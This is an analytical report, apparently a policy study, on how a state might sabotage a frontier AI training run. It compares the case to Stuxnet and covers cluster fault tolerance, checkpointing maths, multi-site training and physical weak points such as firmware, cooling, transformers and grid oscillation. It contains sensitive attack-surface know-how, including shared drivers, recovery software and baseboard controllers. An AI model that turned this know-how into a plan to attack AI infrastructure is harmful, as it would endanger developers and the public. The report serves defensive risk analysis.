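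Training code is also harder to secure than weights. A later RAND report finds that algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a developer's progress, are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. The software a saboteur would want to alter is similarly scattered, and engineers need to be able to edit it. A developer that deserves a high rating for protecting its weights could therefore deserve a lower one for protecting its training process.

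### Knowing what to change

Stuxnet infected about 100,000 computers but almost never interfered with the industrial equipment attached to them. According to Lüders, the malware looked for a particular type of Siemens controller running blocks of software with a particular length and pattern of bytes. If it found no match, it stayed idle. That check kept the attack from damaging other factories, but the attackers could not finish writing the malware until they knew exactly how Natanz had configured its controllers.

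The attackers seem to have gathered this knowledge in several ways. The mole Zetter and Modderkolk described supplied some of it. Kaspersky found that Stuxnet copied controller project files from the computers it infected, and one of the first companies it reached, the automation firm Foolad Technic, probably held plans for many of Iran's largest industrial sites. The attackers infected that company in 2009 and again in 2010, and Kaspersky suspects they valued it as a source of information as well as a route to the target.

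The attackers also needed somewhere to practise. Globes' *NY Times: Stuxnet tested at Dimona* relays the newspaper's January 2011 report that Israel had tested Stuxnet at its Dimona nuclear site on centrifuges "virtually identical" to Iran's. The report relies on unnamed experts, but it fits Langner's inference that the attackers rehearsed on a working cascade. Only a few governments could set up a test bed like that. Hayden reportedly estimated that Stuxnet cost between $1 billion and $2 billion to develop, although SecurityWeek notes that two experienced malware researchers doubt the figure.

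An attack on a training run is much easier to rehearse than the attack on Natanz was. The chips are commercial products, much of the software is open source, and researchers have published many of the methods. A state whose own companies train large models already has clusters to practise on and engineers who know how runs go wrong. It would still have to find out the target's private code and timetable, which of several runs matters most, and what would make the target's engineers suspicious. RAND considers this sort of information difficult to contain, and the spying that Hendrycks describes would collect some of it.

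The rehearsal would be of limited use for two reasons. A test on a few hundred chips may not show what the same interference would do on tens of thousands, and using tens of thousands to practice would delay the attacker's own AI projects. Information about the target also goes out of date. A copy of a developer's training code might be out of date within a month, whereas a plan of the Natanz controllers stayed accurate long enough for the attackers to build a weapon around it.

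Lindsay concludes from Stuxnet that the complexity of such attacks makes offence harder, and defence more feasible, than people assume. He also concludes that cyberattacks mostly add a little to the power strong states already have over weak ones. Later wars support him. *The End of the Gray Zone* (Bahrami, Chang et al., 2026) examines cases from the past three decades and finds that cyberattacks affected the battlefield only when the attacker was already far stronger. Russia's attacks on Ukraine's communications and energy networks in 2022 were limited in scale, and Ukraine recovered quickly. The United States and Israel had a large technical advantage over Iran, and China would not have that advantage over the United States. But China's target would be a private company, whose network may not be as well defended as the Pentagon's.

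### Staying long enough to matter

Stuxnet attacked the Siemens controllers through their legitimate features, not through programming errors. Langner stresses how valuable this was to the attackers. A manufacturer can fix a programming error within days of hearing about it, but a weakness in the basic design may last as long as the equipment.

Stuxnet also needed no supervision once it was in place. In August 2010 Iran's telecommunications provider blocked the servers the attackers had used to monitor and update the malware, but the copies already inside the plant kept running. The attackers could not have stopped them, because the program had no way to disable itself on an infected controller.

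Code planted in a training cluster would have a harder time. Bahrami and colleagues call the general problem environmental fragility: attackers have to establish hidden access long before they use it, and in the meantime a small change to the target's software, hardware or settings can cut them off without anyone noticing that they were there. AI developers make such changes all the time, often every week, simply to make training faster or to fix faults. Suppose that each week's changes have a one-in-ten chance of disabling the planted code. The chance that it survives a twelve-week run is then

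$$0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$$

and the chance that it survives a year is less than one in two hundred. The one-in-ten is only an illustration, but even modest weekly odds add up quickly over the period for which Stuxnet remained hidden.

Time helps the developer less than this suggests, because a saboteur doesn't need a year. Stuxnet had to act repeatedly over months to wear out centrifuges. Sabotage of a training run could take only days, and its effects could remain in the weights after an update removed the code. An attacker with a cooperative employee, or a stolen account that still works, could also reinstall the code.

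The chip drivers, the firmware, and the libraries that carry gradients between chips tend to change more slowly than the developer's own code, which runs on top of them. Many clusters also use the same ones, so a single flaw there might let an attacker into several developers' clusters, whereas the valve attack fitted only one plant.

This is a real advantage, but it has drawbacks. Code in a driver has little information about which run it is affecting or what the developer wants from it, so causing a precise, deniable loss of quality from there would be harder than causing a crude fault. If the attacker's own laboratories use the same chips, they have the same flaw, and warning them about it risks giving it away. Each additional victim also adds a chance of discovery. The March 2010 version of Stuxnet got into Iran's largest steelmaker, spread from there to thousands of computers, and was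 in Russia and Belarus by July. Once somebody finds a flaw in a shared component, one update can fix it for everyone who installs it.

Attackers sometimes stay in a system or return to it. Bahrami and colleagues attribute two cyberattacks on Iran's petrol stations to Israel. The first, in October 2021, disabled about 80 percent of the country's more than 4,300 stations. The second, in December 2023, disabled about 70 percent, although Iran had had two years to strengthen the system. Petrol stations presumably change their software less often than AI laboratories do, so the case is better evidence of attackers' patience than of how long they would last inside a cluster.

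### Will AI make breaking in easier?

Bahrami and colleagues believe that AI can overcome environmental fragility. Instead of planting a tool and hoping that nothing changes, an attacker could leave an AI system to watch the target continuously, adapt to each update and keep several ways in open at once. If they are right, the weekly changes that now protect a training cluster would protect it much less. They concede that the public record contains no complete example of a strategic campaign run this way. (Their lead author Daria Bahrami works for Dreadnode, a company that develops AI for offensive security, which may colour their expectations.)

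AI can already do some parts of such a campaign. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to do reconnaissance, find and exploit flaws, and move through the networks it had entered. In February 2026 the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software, including in code that automated tools had already tested for millions of hours. The second result is more worrying for an AI developer because training runs use so much open-source code. Bahrami and colleagues also cite experiments in which 54 percent of recipients clicked on deceptive emails that AI had written and targeted without human help, about the same rate as for emails written by human experts.

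Defenders can use the same tools. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems searched 54 million lines of code for flaws the organisers had planted. They found 86 percent, compared with 37 percent a year earlier, and repaired 68 percent. Google's Big Sleep system found a flaw in the widely used database program SQLite that only attackers had known about and were preparing to use. The flaw was repaired 48 hours after detection.

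Bahrami and colleagues nevertheless expect attackers to keep the advantage for now. An attacker chooses the time and method and needs only one way in, while a defender has to protect everything. Attackers can also use AI without restrictions, while defenders first have to satisfy procurement and compliance departments. The first reason applies to a training cluster as much as to anything else. The second is less convincing for a leading AI developer than for a water company, because the developer has its own best models before outsiders do and can use them on its own code.

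This evidence is hard to turn into a forecast about clusters because so much of it comes from artificial tests. The contest used planted flaws. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, has models attack simulated networks, which is a sensible way to measure whether a model can carry out a long sequence of steps by itself. A model that improves at this makes attacks easier for people with less skill, and gives a developer an inexpensive way to look for weaknesses before an intruder does. But a real cluster, unlike a simulated network, may have security staff who investigate alarms, cut off suspicious accounts and change the system during an attack, and an intruder who hopes to sabotage a training run covertly must avoid alerting them even once.

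## What happens to a training run when hardware or a whole site fails?

Hardware failures interrupt the largest training runs several times an hour, and each one usually sets the run back by seconds or minutes. Software finds the faulty machine, replaces it or trains without it, and restores the lost state from a saved copy. An attacker who only makes chips fail more often will therefore slow a run without stopping it, and a run spread over several sites can survive the loss of one. Spare machines and additional sites don't help much against a fault in the software they all share.

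### Why one failed chip stops the others

A large model doesn't fit into the memory of one chip, so developers split each copy across many. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Meta in which each copy took up 8,192 chips and the cluster trained 12 copies side by side. Every chip in a copy needs results from others, so if one chip fails, its copy cannot finish the step. The other 11 copies can finish their own calculations, but ordinary synchronous training averages the gradients of all the copies before the next step begins, so nearly 100,000 working chips sit idle because one set of gradients is missing.

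When a chip fails, the others can't continue without it, because standard communication software fixes the full list of participants when a job starts. The operator has to stop the job on every chip and restart it from the last checkpoint. A slow chip is less disruptive, but it delays the whole run because the others wait for it at every step.

Meta's experience with Llama 3 is the usual baseline. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training the company's largest model on 16,384 chips. The job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of those stops, for maintenance or changes of settings, and the other 419 were unexpected, or one every 3.1 hours. About 78 percent of the unexpected stops came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Even so, the cluster spent over 90 percent of the time on useful training, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. *Robust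 LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter interval of 2.78 hours between hardware failures in the same run, but that figure seems to come from dividing the 54 days by all 466 stops, including the planned ones.

Meta attributes 58.7 percent of the unexpected stops to the GPUs, the chips that do the training. That is about ten failures a year for every hundred GPUs, close to the failure rate of the IR-1 centrifuge. But a failed GPU stopped 16,383 others, which were undamaged and could resume within minutes, whereas a crashed centrifuge was scrap but didn't stop its cascade.

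If chips fail independently of each other, the average time between failures in a cluster, *M*, shrinks in proportion to the number of chips, *N*:

$$M = \frac{M_{chip}}{N}$$

By this rule, each of Meta's chips caused an unexpected stop about once in 5.8 years, and a cluster of 100,000 such chips would stop every half hour. Real clusters only roughly follow the rule. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's figures of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 chips and 2.7 hours for one on 16,000, so a job with sixteen times as many chips failed only three times as often. Reliability also improves with practice. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that Meta recorded more than 40 interruptions in two weeks when it trained an earlier model, OPT-175B, on just 992 chips, which is about six times the rate per chip for Llama 3.

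### Detect, replace, reload, resume

*LLM360 K2* (2025) describes recovery in its simplest form. The team trained a model on 480 chips in 60 servers and kept four more servers in reserve. When a server failed, which happened almost every week, they replaced it with a spare and relaunched the job from the latest checkpoint. Large clusters go through the same steps, but failures come too often for people to handle each one, so software handles most of the recovery.

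Recovery starts with detecting the failure. A program that crashes produces an error message immediately, but one that hangs produces none, and standard software may wait 30 or 60 minutes before timing out. ByteRobust, the recovery system that Wan and colleagues built at ByteDance, inspects the machines every few seconds. It detects a lost GPU within 10 seconds and a dead network card within 30. It also monitors the training itself and treats a fivefold jump in the loss as a sign of a problem.

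Finding the machine responsible can be harder, because when one stalls they all stall. Meta's tool maps which chips are waiting for which others and follows the chain back to the one holding them up. Salpekar and colleagues tested it by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures in jobs of a few hundred chips each, and it identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time. ByteRobust is less precise. It compares what the training program is doing on each machine, finds the group that differs from the rest, and removes the whole group. In a job on 9,600 chips, that typically means removing eight machines to get rid of one or two bad ones. Wan and colleagues consider this worthwhile, because thousands of chips would otherwise sit idle while someone looked for the exact machine.

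ByteDance keeps spare machines in a low-power sleep, already tested and loaded with the training software. To decide how many it needs, it estimates how often a single machine fails, assumes that machines fail independently, and keeps enough spares to cover 99 percent of cases. For a job on 1,024 machines, that means four spares. Waking a spare is much quicker than returning all the machines to the company's scheduling system and requesting a new set, which could take five minutes at Meta.

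Each chip then loads its part of the checkpoint, the machines reconnect, and the cluster repeats the work it had done since the last save. Some of this gets slower as clusters grow. In Meta's tests, reconnecting took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first step after a restart can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal one. Altogether, restarting 98,000 chips took up to ten minutes, even after Meta's engineers had worked hard to speed it up.

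Replacing machines doesn't help if a change to the developer's own code caused the fault. ByteDance recorded about 55,000 incidents in three months across 778,135 training jobs, and roughly one in six was an engineer stopping a job to change code or data. When a job keeps failing on healthy machines, ByteRobust returns to an earlier version of the code. This resolved about nine percent of failures in 19 of the company's largest jobs. Rolling back would also remove sabotage in a recent update, even if nobody recognised it as sabotage, provided that it made the job crash. It wouldn't fix a flaw in firmware or remove an intruder's code that was already in the earlier version.

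### How much time do large runs lose?

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a way to avoid most of the wait. Google trained these models in more than one data centre, on several pods, each a group of 8,960 of its own chips. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. When a chip failed, the software dropped the block of chips that contained it and continued with the rest, at about 97 percent of full speed, until the block came back. Each interruption lasted tens of seconds, whereas the older method of waiting for healthy machines had taken ten minutes or more.

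| Run | Chips | Average time between failures | Time spent training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 186 minutes | Over 90% | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| ByteDance production model, three months | 9,600 | Not stated | Up to 97% | Wan and colleagues |
| Recurring job at Meta | About 32,000 | About 2.6 hours | 95–97% | Salpekar and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 | Several pods of 8,960 | Less than 30 minutes | 93.4% | *Gemini 2.5* |
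| Meta's largest cluster, older method | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% (estimate) | Salpekar and colleagues |
| Meta's largest cluster, newer method | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 80% (estimate) | Salpekar and colleagues |

(The 2.6 hours assumes eight chips per server, because Meta gives the rate as 2.3 interruptions a day for every thousand servers.)

The percentages are not strictly comparable. Google's 93.4 percent is the time its chips spent computing, but about 4.5 percent of the steps they computed were repeats or were rolled back by engineers debugging the model, which leaves about 89 percent for new progress. Scale seems to matter as well. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) compares the 93 percent with a similar figure of 97 percent for the first Gemini models, which Google trained on a smaller scale. The larger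 run lost more time even though it had better recovery software.

A cluster that fails every 18 minutes and needs ten minutes to restart trains for eight minutes out of 18, which is Meta's figure of 44 percent. Salpekar and colleagues therefore changed the method so that only the copy of the model with the failed chip has to restart. The other 11 copies pause briefly and continue, and the repaired copy later fetches the current weights from one of them. If the pauses total three minutes in every 18, the cluster trains with all 12 copies for eight minutes and with 11 for seven, which raises the figure to 80 percent.

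Meta tested this on 98,000 chips by shutting down one of the copies. The cluster paused for about three minutes after the shutdown and for another 100 seconds when the copy rejoined. The 80 percent figure is somewhat high because it assumes pauses totaling only three minutes, which appears to factor in two software fixes that Meta had made but not yet tested at that scale. With the measured pauses, the figure would be about 72 percent. However, the assumed failure rate may also be too high. If servers failed as rarely as they did in the 32,000-chip job, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop every 50 minutes rather than every 18.

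All these figures are for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model by reinforcement learning, in which some chips generate answers to problems while others use the results to adjust the weights. Recovery software designed for pre-training works less well in this phase. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) tested jobs on 128 chips with a fault introduced every ten steps. Restarts took 20 percent of the total time with ByteRobust and less than five percent with a system designed for reinforcement learning. The test was small and its failure rate was artificially high, but it suggests that a developer's record in pre-training may overstate how well the rest of training can recover from failures.

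### How often should a developer save?

Saving checkpoints more often takes more time but reduces the work lost when something fails. A short calculation gives the best interval and an idea of how much a saboteur could gain by making chips fail more often.

Suppose that training pauses for a time *d* at each save, and that the developer saves after every *t* minutes of training. Saving then uses up about *d*/*t* of the time. Failures arrive every *M* minutes on average. A failure is equally likely at any moment between two saves, so it destroys half an interval's work on average, which adds *t*/(2*M*). The share of time lost is

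$$L = \frac{d}{t} + \frac{t}{2M}$$

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. To find the minimum, set the derivative, $-d/t^2 + 1/(2M)$, equal to zero:

$$t = \sqrt{2dM}$$

At that interval the two terms are equal and add up to $\sqrt{2d/M}$. Each failure also costs the restart time, *R*, however often the developer saves, so the total loss is

$$L = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{M}} + \frac{R}{M}$$

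Llama 3's training run averaged 186 minutes between failures. If a save takes 15 seconds and a restart takes five minutes, the best interval between saves is about 9.6 minutes. At that interval, saving and repeated work take up 5.2 percent of the time and restarts another 2.7 percent, for a total of about eight percent.

If a saboteur tripled the number of failures, one would occur every 62 minutes. The best interval between saves would fall to 5.6 minutes, and the loss would rise to about 17 percent. A 90-day run, which contains about 83 days of useful training, would then take about 100 days. A developer who didn't notice the change and kept saving every 9.6 minutes would lose only slightly more, about 18 percent.

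The formula is an approximation. It assumes that failures are random and independent, that the developer notices them immediately, that every checkpoint is sound, and that a second failure rarely happens before the cluster has recovered from the first. The last assumption breaks down when failures are very frequent. If failures strike at random at a constant average rate, including during recovery, the expected time needed to complete and save *t* minutes of training is

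$$T = M e^{R/M}\left(e^{(t+d)/M} - 1\right)$$

For the two cases above, the fuller formula gives losses of 7.6 and 15.8 percent, so the simpler one is good enough. But with a failure every 18 minutes and a ten-minute restart, as in Meta's estimate, the simpler formula gives a loss of 72 percent and the fuller one 52 percent.

According to the fuller formula, a 90-day run would finish six months late if the cluster failed about every six minutes, more than thirty times as often as Meta's did. Engineers would be unlikely to attribute that many failures to chance, and they would probably stop the run to look for the cause long before the delay reached six months.

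Faster methods of saving reduce the saboteur's gain further. On a cluster of 16,384 chips, Wan and colleagues found that a conventional save paused training for about 13 seconds, close to the 15 in the example. ByteRobust cut the pause to 0.02 seconds by copying the data into ordinary computer memory while the chips kept calculating. With a pause that short, the best interval between saves under the formula is about 20 seconds, and ByteRobust saves after every step. In the example, the loss would fall to about three percent at the normal failure rate and eight percent at triple that rate. Tripling the failures would then delay the run by about five days. Nearly all of that delay would be restart time, which methods like Google's reduce.

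### Training at several sites

A saboteur might disable a whole site, for instance by cutting its power. ByteRobust's rapid checkpoints would then be of little use, because it backs up each machine's data on another machine in the same cluster. It chooses pairs that are unlikely to fail together, but a site-wide failure would disable both. The developer therefore needs a copy outside the site. Meta writes a full checkpoint to remote storage every 100 steps, or roughly every half hour, so even after an abrupt shutdown the run should lose little finished work if that storage survives.

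The developer would still need chips to continue the run. Suppose it has spread a 90-day run equally over four sites and permanently loses one on day 45. The other three can do the remaining work in 60 days instead of 45. If all the chips were at the failed site, the run would stop until the developer repaired that site or found capacity elsewhere.

Running one training job at several sites is difficult because the copies of the model must exchange so much data. In ordinary training, they share a complete gradient, one number per weight, at every step. For a model with 12 billion weights, at two bytes per number, the gradient is 24 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection of 5 gigabits per second would take 38 seconds, when a step might otherwise last only a few seconds. Chips within a copy communicate even more often, so Meta kept each copy inside one building and exchanged only gradients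 between buildings.

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, reduces the traffic by letting sites work alone for a while. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, explain the method and develop it further. In its basic form it works like this:

1. All *K* sites start from the same weights, $\theta_{old}$.
2. Each site trains on its own share of the data for *H* steps and arrives at slightly different weights, $\theta_k$.
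3. The sites calculate how far their weights have moved on average:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\theta_{old} - \theta_k)$$

4. They treat this average as if it were a gradient, update the shared weights with it, and start again:

$$\theta_{new} = \theta_{old} - \eta_{out}\,\Delta$$

If the step size $\eta_{out}$ is 1, the new weights are the average of the sites' weights. In practice, developers get better models by also using earlier updates. Either way, the sites communicate once every *H* steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of *H*. A later version avoids peaks in traffic by sending the weights in pieces, a different piece at each step. With 24 pieces, the 12-billion-weight model would send one gigabyte at a time, which the 5-gigabit connection could carry in 1.6 seconds while training continued.

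Both of those versions still require the sites to wait for each other, so one failed site would hold up the rest. Douillard and colleagues removed the waiting by having a central program merge updates from whichever sites are working and send back the result. A site that returns after a long absence copies the current weights from another. Their simulations assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, which for 1.2 million chips means a failure every 26 seconds. A single conventional cluster that could drop failed blocks of chips, as Google's does, did useful work 58 percent of the time. Dividing the same chips into eight independent groups raised this to 88 percent. The resulting models were about equally good, with 5-billion-weight versions averaging 69.7 and 69.8 on text benchmarks.

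Google DeepMind (2026) has also used this method to train a model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. That model had only 12 billion weights, whereas the one in Meta's 98,000-chip test had several trillion. Douillard and colleagues report that the method compares better with conventional training as models grow, but they compared the two only up to 9 billion weights.

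The documented multi-site runs at the frontier still rely on synchronous training over fast connections. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google combined pods in several data centres to train its first Gemini models, and Google did so again for Gemini 2.5. Meta's 98,000 chips were in four buildings close together, an arrangement that protects against a fire or a cooling failure in one building, but much less against a regional power cut or an attack on the whole campus. Developers therefore already disperse their training runs, but not yet in the way that would best survive the loss of a site.

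### What do the backups have in common?

Spares and extra sites are valuable because they seldom fail together. If each of four sites has a one percent chance of failing during a run, independently of the others, the chance that all four fail is one in a hundred million. If the sites also share a component that has a 0.1 percent chance of taking all four down, that is 100,000 times more likely than four separate failures. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and a saboteur has good reason to look for a shared component that could cause one.

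Calculations of how many spares a cluster needs are mostly based on the assumption that its parts fail independently. *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs* (Vasudev and Pichika, 2026) assumes this when it estimates that 130 of the 144 blocks in one of Google's pods will be working at the same time for 95 percent of the month. ByteDance makes the same assumption about machines when it keeps four spares for 1,024. Its engineers also test for a failed network switch that disables 32 machines at once, eight times the number of spares, but they treat such events as rare. That is sensible for accidents, but a saboteur could cause such a failure deliberately.

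More spares wouldn't help if the fault were in software, because ByteDance's sleeping spares run the same software as the machines they replace. The machines also share the software that manages failures. Google coordinated all the chips that trained Gemini 2.5 from a single program with a view of the entire run, and says this design made it simpler to drop faulty blocks and find bad chips. Even the system that Douillard and colleagues designed to isolate failures uses one program to merge the updates and another, called Pathways, to manage all the groups. The merging program runs on ordinary processors, which are more reliable than AI chips. That protects against accidents, but an intruder who got into either program could affect every site.

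Shared faults already occur by accident. A firmware bug in Meta's storage drives made a growing number of them stop saving new data, on a cluster where such failures had previously been negligible. The drives failed at different times, so the recovery software could remove the affected servers as usual. If they had all failed in the same hour, there would not have been enough spares. At ByteDance, a diagnostic tool that checked GPUs for faults removed a setting that held their speed constant, which slowed training. Both problems were in components that a developer installs on thousands of machines without much thought.

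Natanz had the same weakness in its Cascade Protection System, which Stuxnet used to attack the centrifuges. A cluster's recovery software has similar control over a training run because it can remove machines, stop the job and replace the training code.

Taking over the valves at Natanz could break rotors, but a cluster whose recovery software fails usually still has working chips and, if the developer has kept a separate copy, a usable checkpoint. This doesn't apply to attacks that destroy hard-to-replace equipment. Operators would also notice 100,000 idle chips within minutes. This kind of common-mode failure therefore suits an open cyberattack better than covert sabotage, which would have to leave the cluster running and, for instance, make it produce wrong results without triggering a failure.

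## Can an intruder destroy the chips, cooling or power supply?

An intruder could probably stop a training cluster by cutting off its power or cooling, but would struggle to destroy most of its chips that way, because chips that overheat slow down and then switch off. Large power transformers are a more serious weakness, since a replacement can take two to four years to arrive. But they are hard to destroy by remote command, and the loss of one would be obvious.

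### Why chips don't break like rotors

A chip stores almost no energy, unlike an IR-1 rotor, which spins with enough energy to wreck itself. The chip heats up only while current flows through it, so slowing or stopping it is the safe response to nearly any fault.

If coolant stops flowing around a chip, its temperature rises at a rate of roughly

$$\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta t} = \frac{P}{mc}$$

where *P* is the power the chip draws, *m* is the mass of the chip and the metal plate that cools it, and *c* is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of that metal by one degree. Suppose a 700-watt chip sits under one kilogram of copper, for which *c* is 385 joules. It warms by about 1.8 degrees a second, and if it started 30 degrees below its limit it gets there in about 16 seconds. No technician could react in time, but electronics easily can. Cutting the chip's power by 80 percent stretches the 16 seconds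 to more than 80, and switching it off ends the heating.

AI chips measure their own temperature and lower their speed and voltage when they get near the limit. If the temperature keeps rising, they shut off at a higher threshold. In server processors, dedicated circuits usually trigger this shutdown without involving the operating system. Other protections are even harder for an intruder to reach, such as fuses, which melt when too much current flows through them, regardless of what the software does. At Natanz, by contrast, the system that protected the cascades ran on controllers that Stuxnet had infected.

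Hardware protection has gaps. Firmware sets some of the voltage and current limits, so an intruder who can rewrite it may be able to loosen them. An intruder could also keep chips hot, but below the shutdown threshold, to try to wear them out early. That would resemble Stuxnet's slow attrition, but the training run would visibly slow down. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that overheating can cut throughput by tens of percent for seconds to hours. Busy processors and congested network links have the same effect, so engineers might spend some time investigating the wrong cause.

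The number of chips involved also protects the developer. If a saboteur destroys a share *x* of a cluster at the start of a run and the developer can't replace any of it, a run that should take 90 days takes about

$$T = \frac{90}{1-x}$$

days. Losing a tenth of the chips, roughly the share of centrifuges that Iran lost to Stuxnet, adds ten days. To add six months, the saboteur would have to destroy two thirds of them.

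### Firmware, cooling, controls and transformers

The table lists the main parts of a data centre that are easier to damage than the chips or harder to replace. Daejeon is the South Korean city where a battery fire shut down a government data centre in September 2025. Entries marked "estimate" are inferences from how the equipment works.

| Part | Likely damage | When operators would notice | Time to repair or replace |
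|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and server firmware | Servers that won't start, or chips that wear out early | Minutes for dead servers, perhaps months for wear (estimate) | Hours to reload firmware, much longer to replace boards or chips (estimate) |
| Liquid cooling | Chips that slow down or switch off; leaks | Seconds to minutes (estimate) | Under two days to restart cooling at Daejeon |
| Building controls | Loss of power or cooling; broken pumps or generators | Minutes (estimate) | Hours to days if nothing breaks (estimate) |
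| Backup batteries | Fire, smoke and water damage | Immediately | 95 days to restore every service at Daejeon |
| Large transformers | Loss of grid power | Immediately | About 2.5 to 4 years for a new unit |

Security specialists worry most about the firmware in the baseboard management controller, a small computer on a server's main board that monitors temperature, voltage and power, and keeps working when the server is off. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the security consultancy Gladstone AI, call it a dream target for anyone who wants to "Stuxnet" an AI project. They say that the Taiwanese company ASPEED makes 70 percent of the chips for these controllers, and that every server in Nvidia's DGX line contains one.

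A flaw in such a common part could let an intruder into thousands of servers at once. It is less clear how much the intruder could then break, because Harris and Harris redacted their description of what an attacker could do with the controller. If the attack only corrupts firmware, technicians can reload it or swap the boards, and the expensive chips survive. Dead servers would also expose the attack, since recovery software checks machines every few seconds.

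Cooling is easier to interrupt than to ruin. At Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), an accidental failure in one backup power supply stopped the cooling, even though the laboratory had three sets of chillers and water pumps on three separate backup supplies. Staff began shutting down computers to reduce the load, and switched them back on once power and cooling returned. They could not at first explain why the pumps had failed. A saboteur would look for this kind of hidden dependency, but at Brookhaven it only interrupted operations. Liquid cooling adds the risk of leaks, which can ruin nearby electronics, though a leak usually affects a few racks rather than a whole hall.

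Programmable logic controllers, the class of device that Stuxnet attacked, often run the pumps, chillers and electrical switches of a data centre. Harris and Harris call these controllers an underrated way for attackers to get in but describe no case of such an attack. Engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory showed in a 2007 test that remote commands alone can wreck a diesel generator. Data centres keep rows of such generators for emergencies, but losing them would stop a training run only if the grid also failed.

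False readings would also be harder to sustain than at Natanz, where the centrifuge operators relied on instruments whose readings passed through the infected controllers. In a cluster, the chips have their own temperature sensors, and the training software records how long each step takes. If an intruder stopped the pumps and faked the building's temperature display, thousands of chips would still slow down, and their sensors would still show that they were hot.

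Transformers, which step the grid's high voltage down to a level the site can use, are the hardest part to replace. POWER's *Transformers in 2026* cites a survey by the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie from the second quarter of 2025, which found average waits of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power stations to the grid. By May 2026 the longest waits for high-capacity units had reached four years, according to pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026).

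A transformer has few moving parts for malware to misuse, and its protective switches disconnect it when the current is abnormal. An intruder who took over those switches could black out the site, but engineers could close them again once they regained control. Destroying the transformer itself would probably take explosives, gunfire or a fault built in at the factory. Harris and Harris claim that Chinese-made transformers have arrived with hidden electronics that could serve as back doors. Publicly, they support this serious charge only with a link to a Christian Broadcasting Network story, which is thin evidence.

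### Can a training run shake the grid?

The most direct physical link between training software and heavy machinery is the power grid, even without sabotage. The chips in a cluster draw close to their maximum power while they calculate, but when they all pause to exchange gradients, some draw little more than when idle.

*EasyRider*, a Stanford paper (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a cluster with 50,000 chips. The cluster draws 35 megawatts while its chips calculate and 7 while they communicate, so its demand drops by 28 megawatts within milliseconds and soon jumps back. Even a fast gas turbine can change its output by only 10 to 20 megawatts a minute, so it would need one to three minutes to follow a single drop, and the drops come every few seconds.

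The size of the swings is only part of the problem. Power systems have natural frequencies, like a child's swing, and small pushes at the right rhythm build up into large movements. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, measured the power of a large training job and found most of the variation between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. They describe three ranges that concern grid operators:

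- below about 1 cycle a second, regions of the grid can oscillate against each other over long transmission lines;
- from 1 to 2.5, generators in the same plant or in neighbouring ones can do so;
- from about 7 to more than 100, the long shaft of a steam turbine can twist back and forth until the metal tires or breaks.

A power station's heavy spinning shaft is like a centrifuge rotor in that vibration at the wrong frequency can break it. The measured job's power swings mostly missed the shaft's range, overlapping the first two ranges but ending well short of 7 cycles a second. A risk to shafts would have to come from weaker, faster components of the swings, or from future jobs whose power use swings faster.

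The evidence of actual harm is also mixed. In January 2019, a disturbance of only about 200 megawatts from a faulty generating unit in Florida set off oscillations across the eastern American grid. Choukse and colleagues write that this caused no serious disruption. Jensen and colleagues, apparently describing the same event, attribute it to an oscillating load and say that it damaged generators hundreds of miles away. The two accounts can't both be right. Choukse and colleagues, who might have been expected to stress the danger, give the milder one and report no case of a training run breaking a generator.

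Choukse and colleagues tested three ways to smooth the demand. The first, a program called Firefly, gives chips pointless calculations whenever their power use drops. It slowed the real work by less than five percent. The second is a feature of NVIDIA's GB200 chips that limits how fast their power use can rise or fall and sets a minimum level. In a simulation with the minimum at 90 percent of the chip's rated power, energy use rose by 10.5 percent. The third is to put batteries in the racks, which wastes less energy but costs more to install.

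The first two depend on software or on settings that an administrator can change, so an intruder with enough access could turn them off. The engineers therefore want a monitoring system that detects dangerous rhythms and can slow or disconnect the cluster. That would protect the grid, but it would add another system that can stop a training run. Jensen and colleagues prefer to use electrical hardware that smooths the swings without relying on software. They have built a 10-kilowatt prototype, while a modern AI rack can draw more than 100 kilowatts.

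If smoothing failed, the site would probably lose its grid connection before anything large broke. This can also be dangerous if many sites disconnect together. In July 2024, a transmission line fault caused data centres in Northern Virginia to disconnect 1.5 gigawatts of demand at once, and grid operators had to act quickly to prevent wider outages. A state that deliberately caused such an event would be attacking the public as well as an AI developer, and the victim probably wouldn't treat it as a technical fault.

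### A battery fire and a war

Backup batteries are the part of a data centre most like a centrifuge rotor in that they contain the energy that can destroy them. On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery exploded in a fifth-floor server room at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon and started a fire. The fire burned until the next day and destroyed all 384 batteries of the backup power system, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems*.

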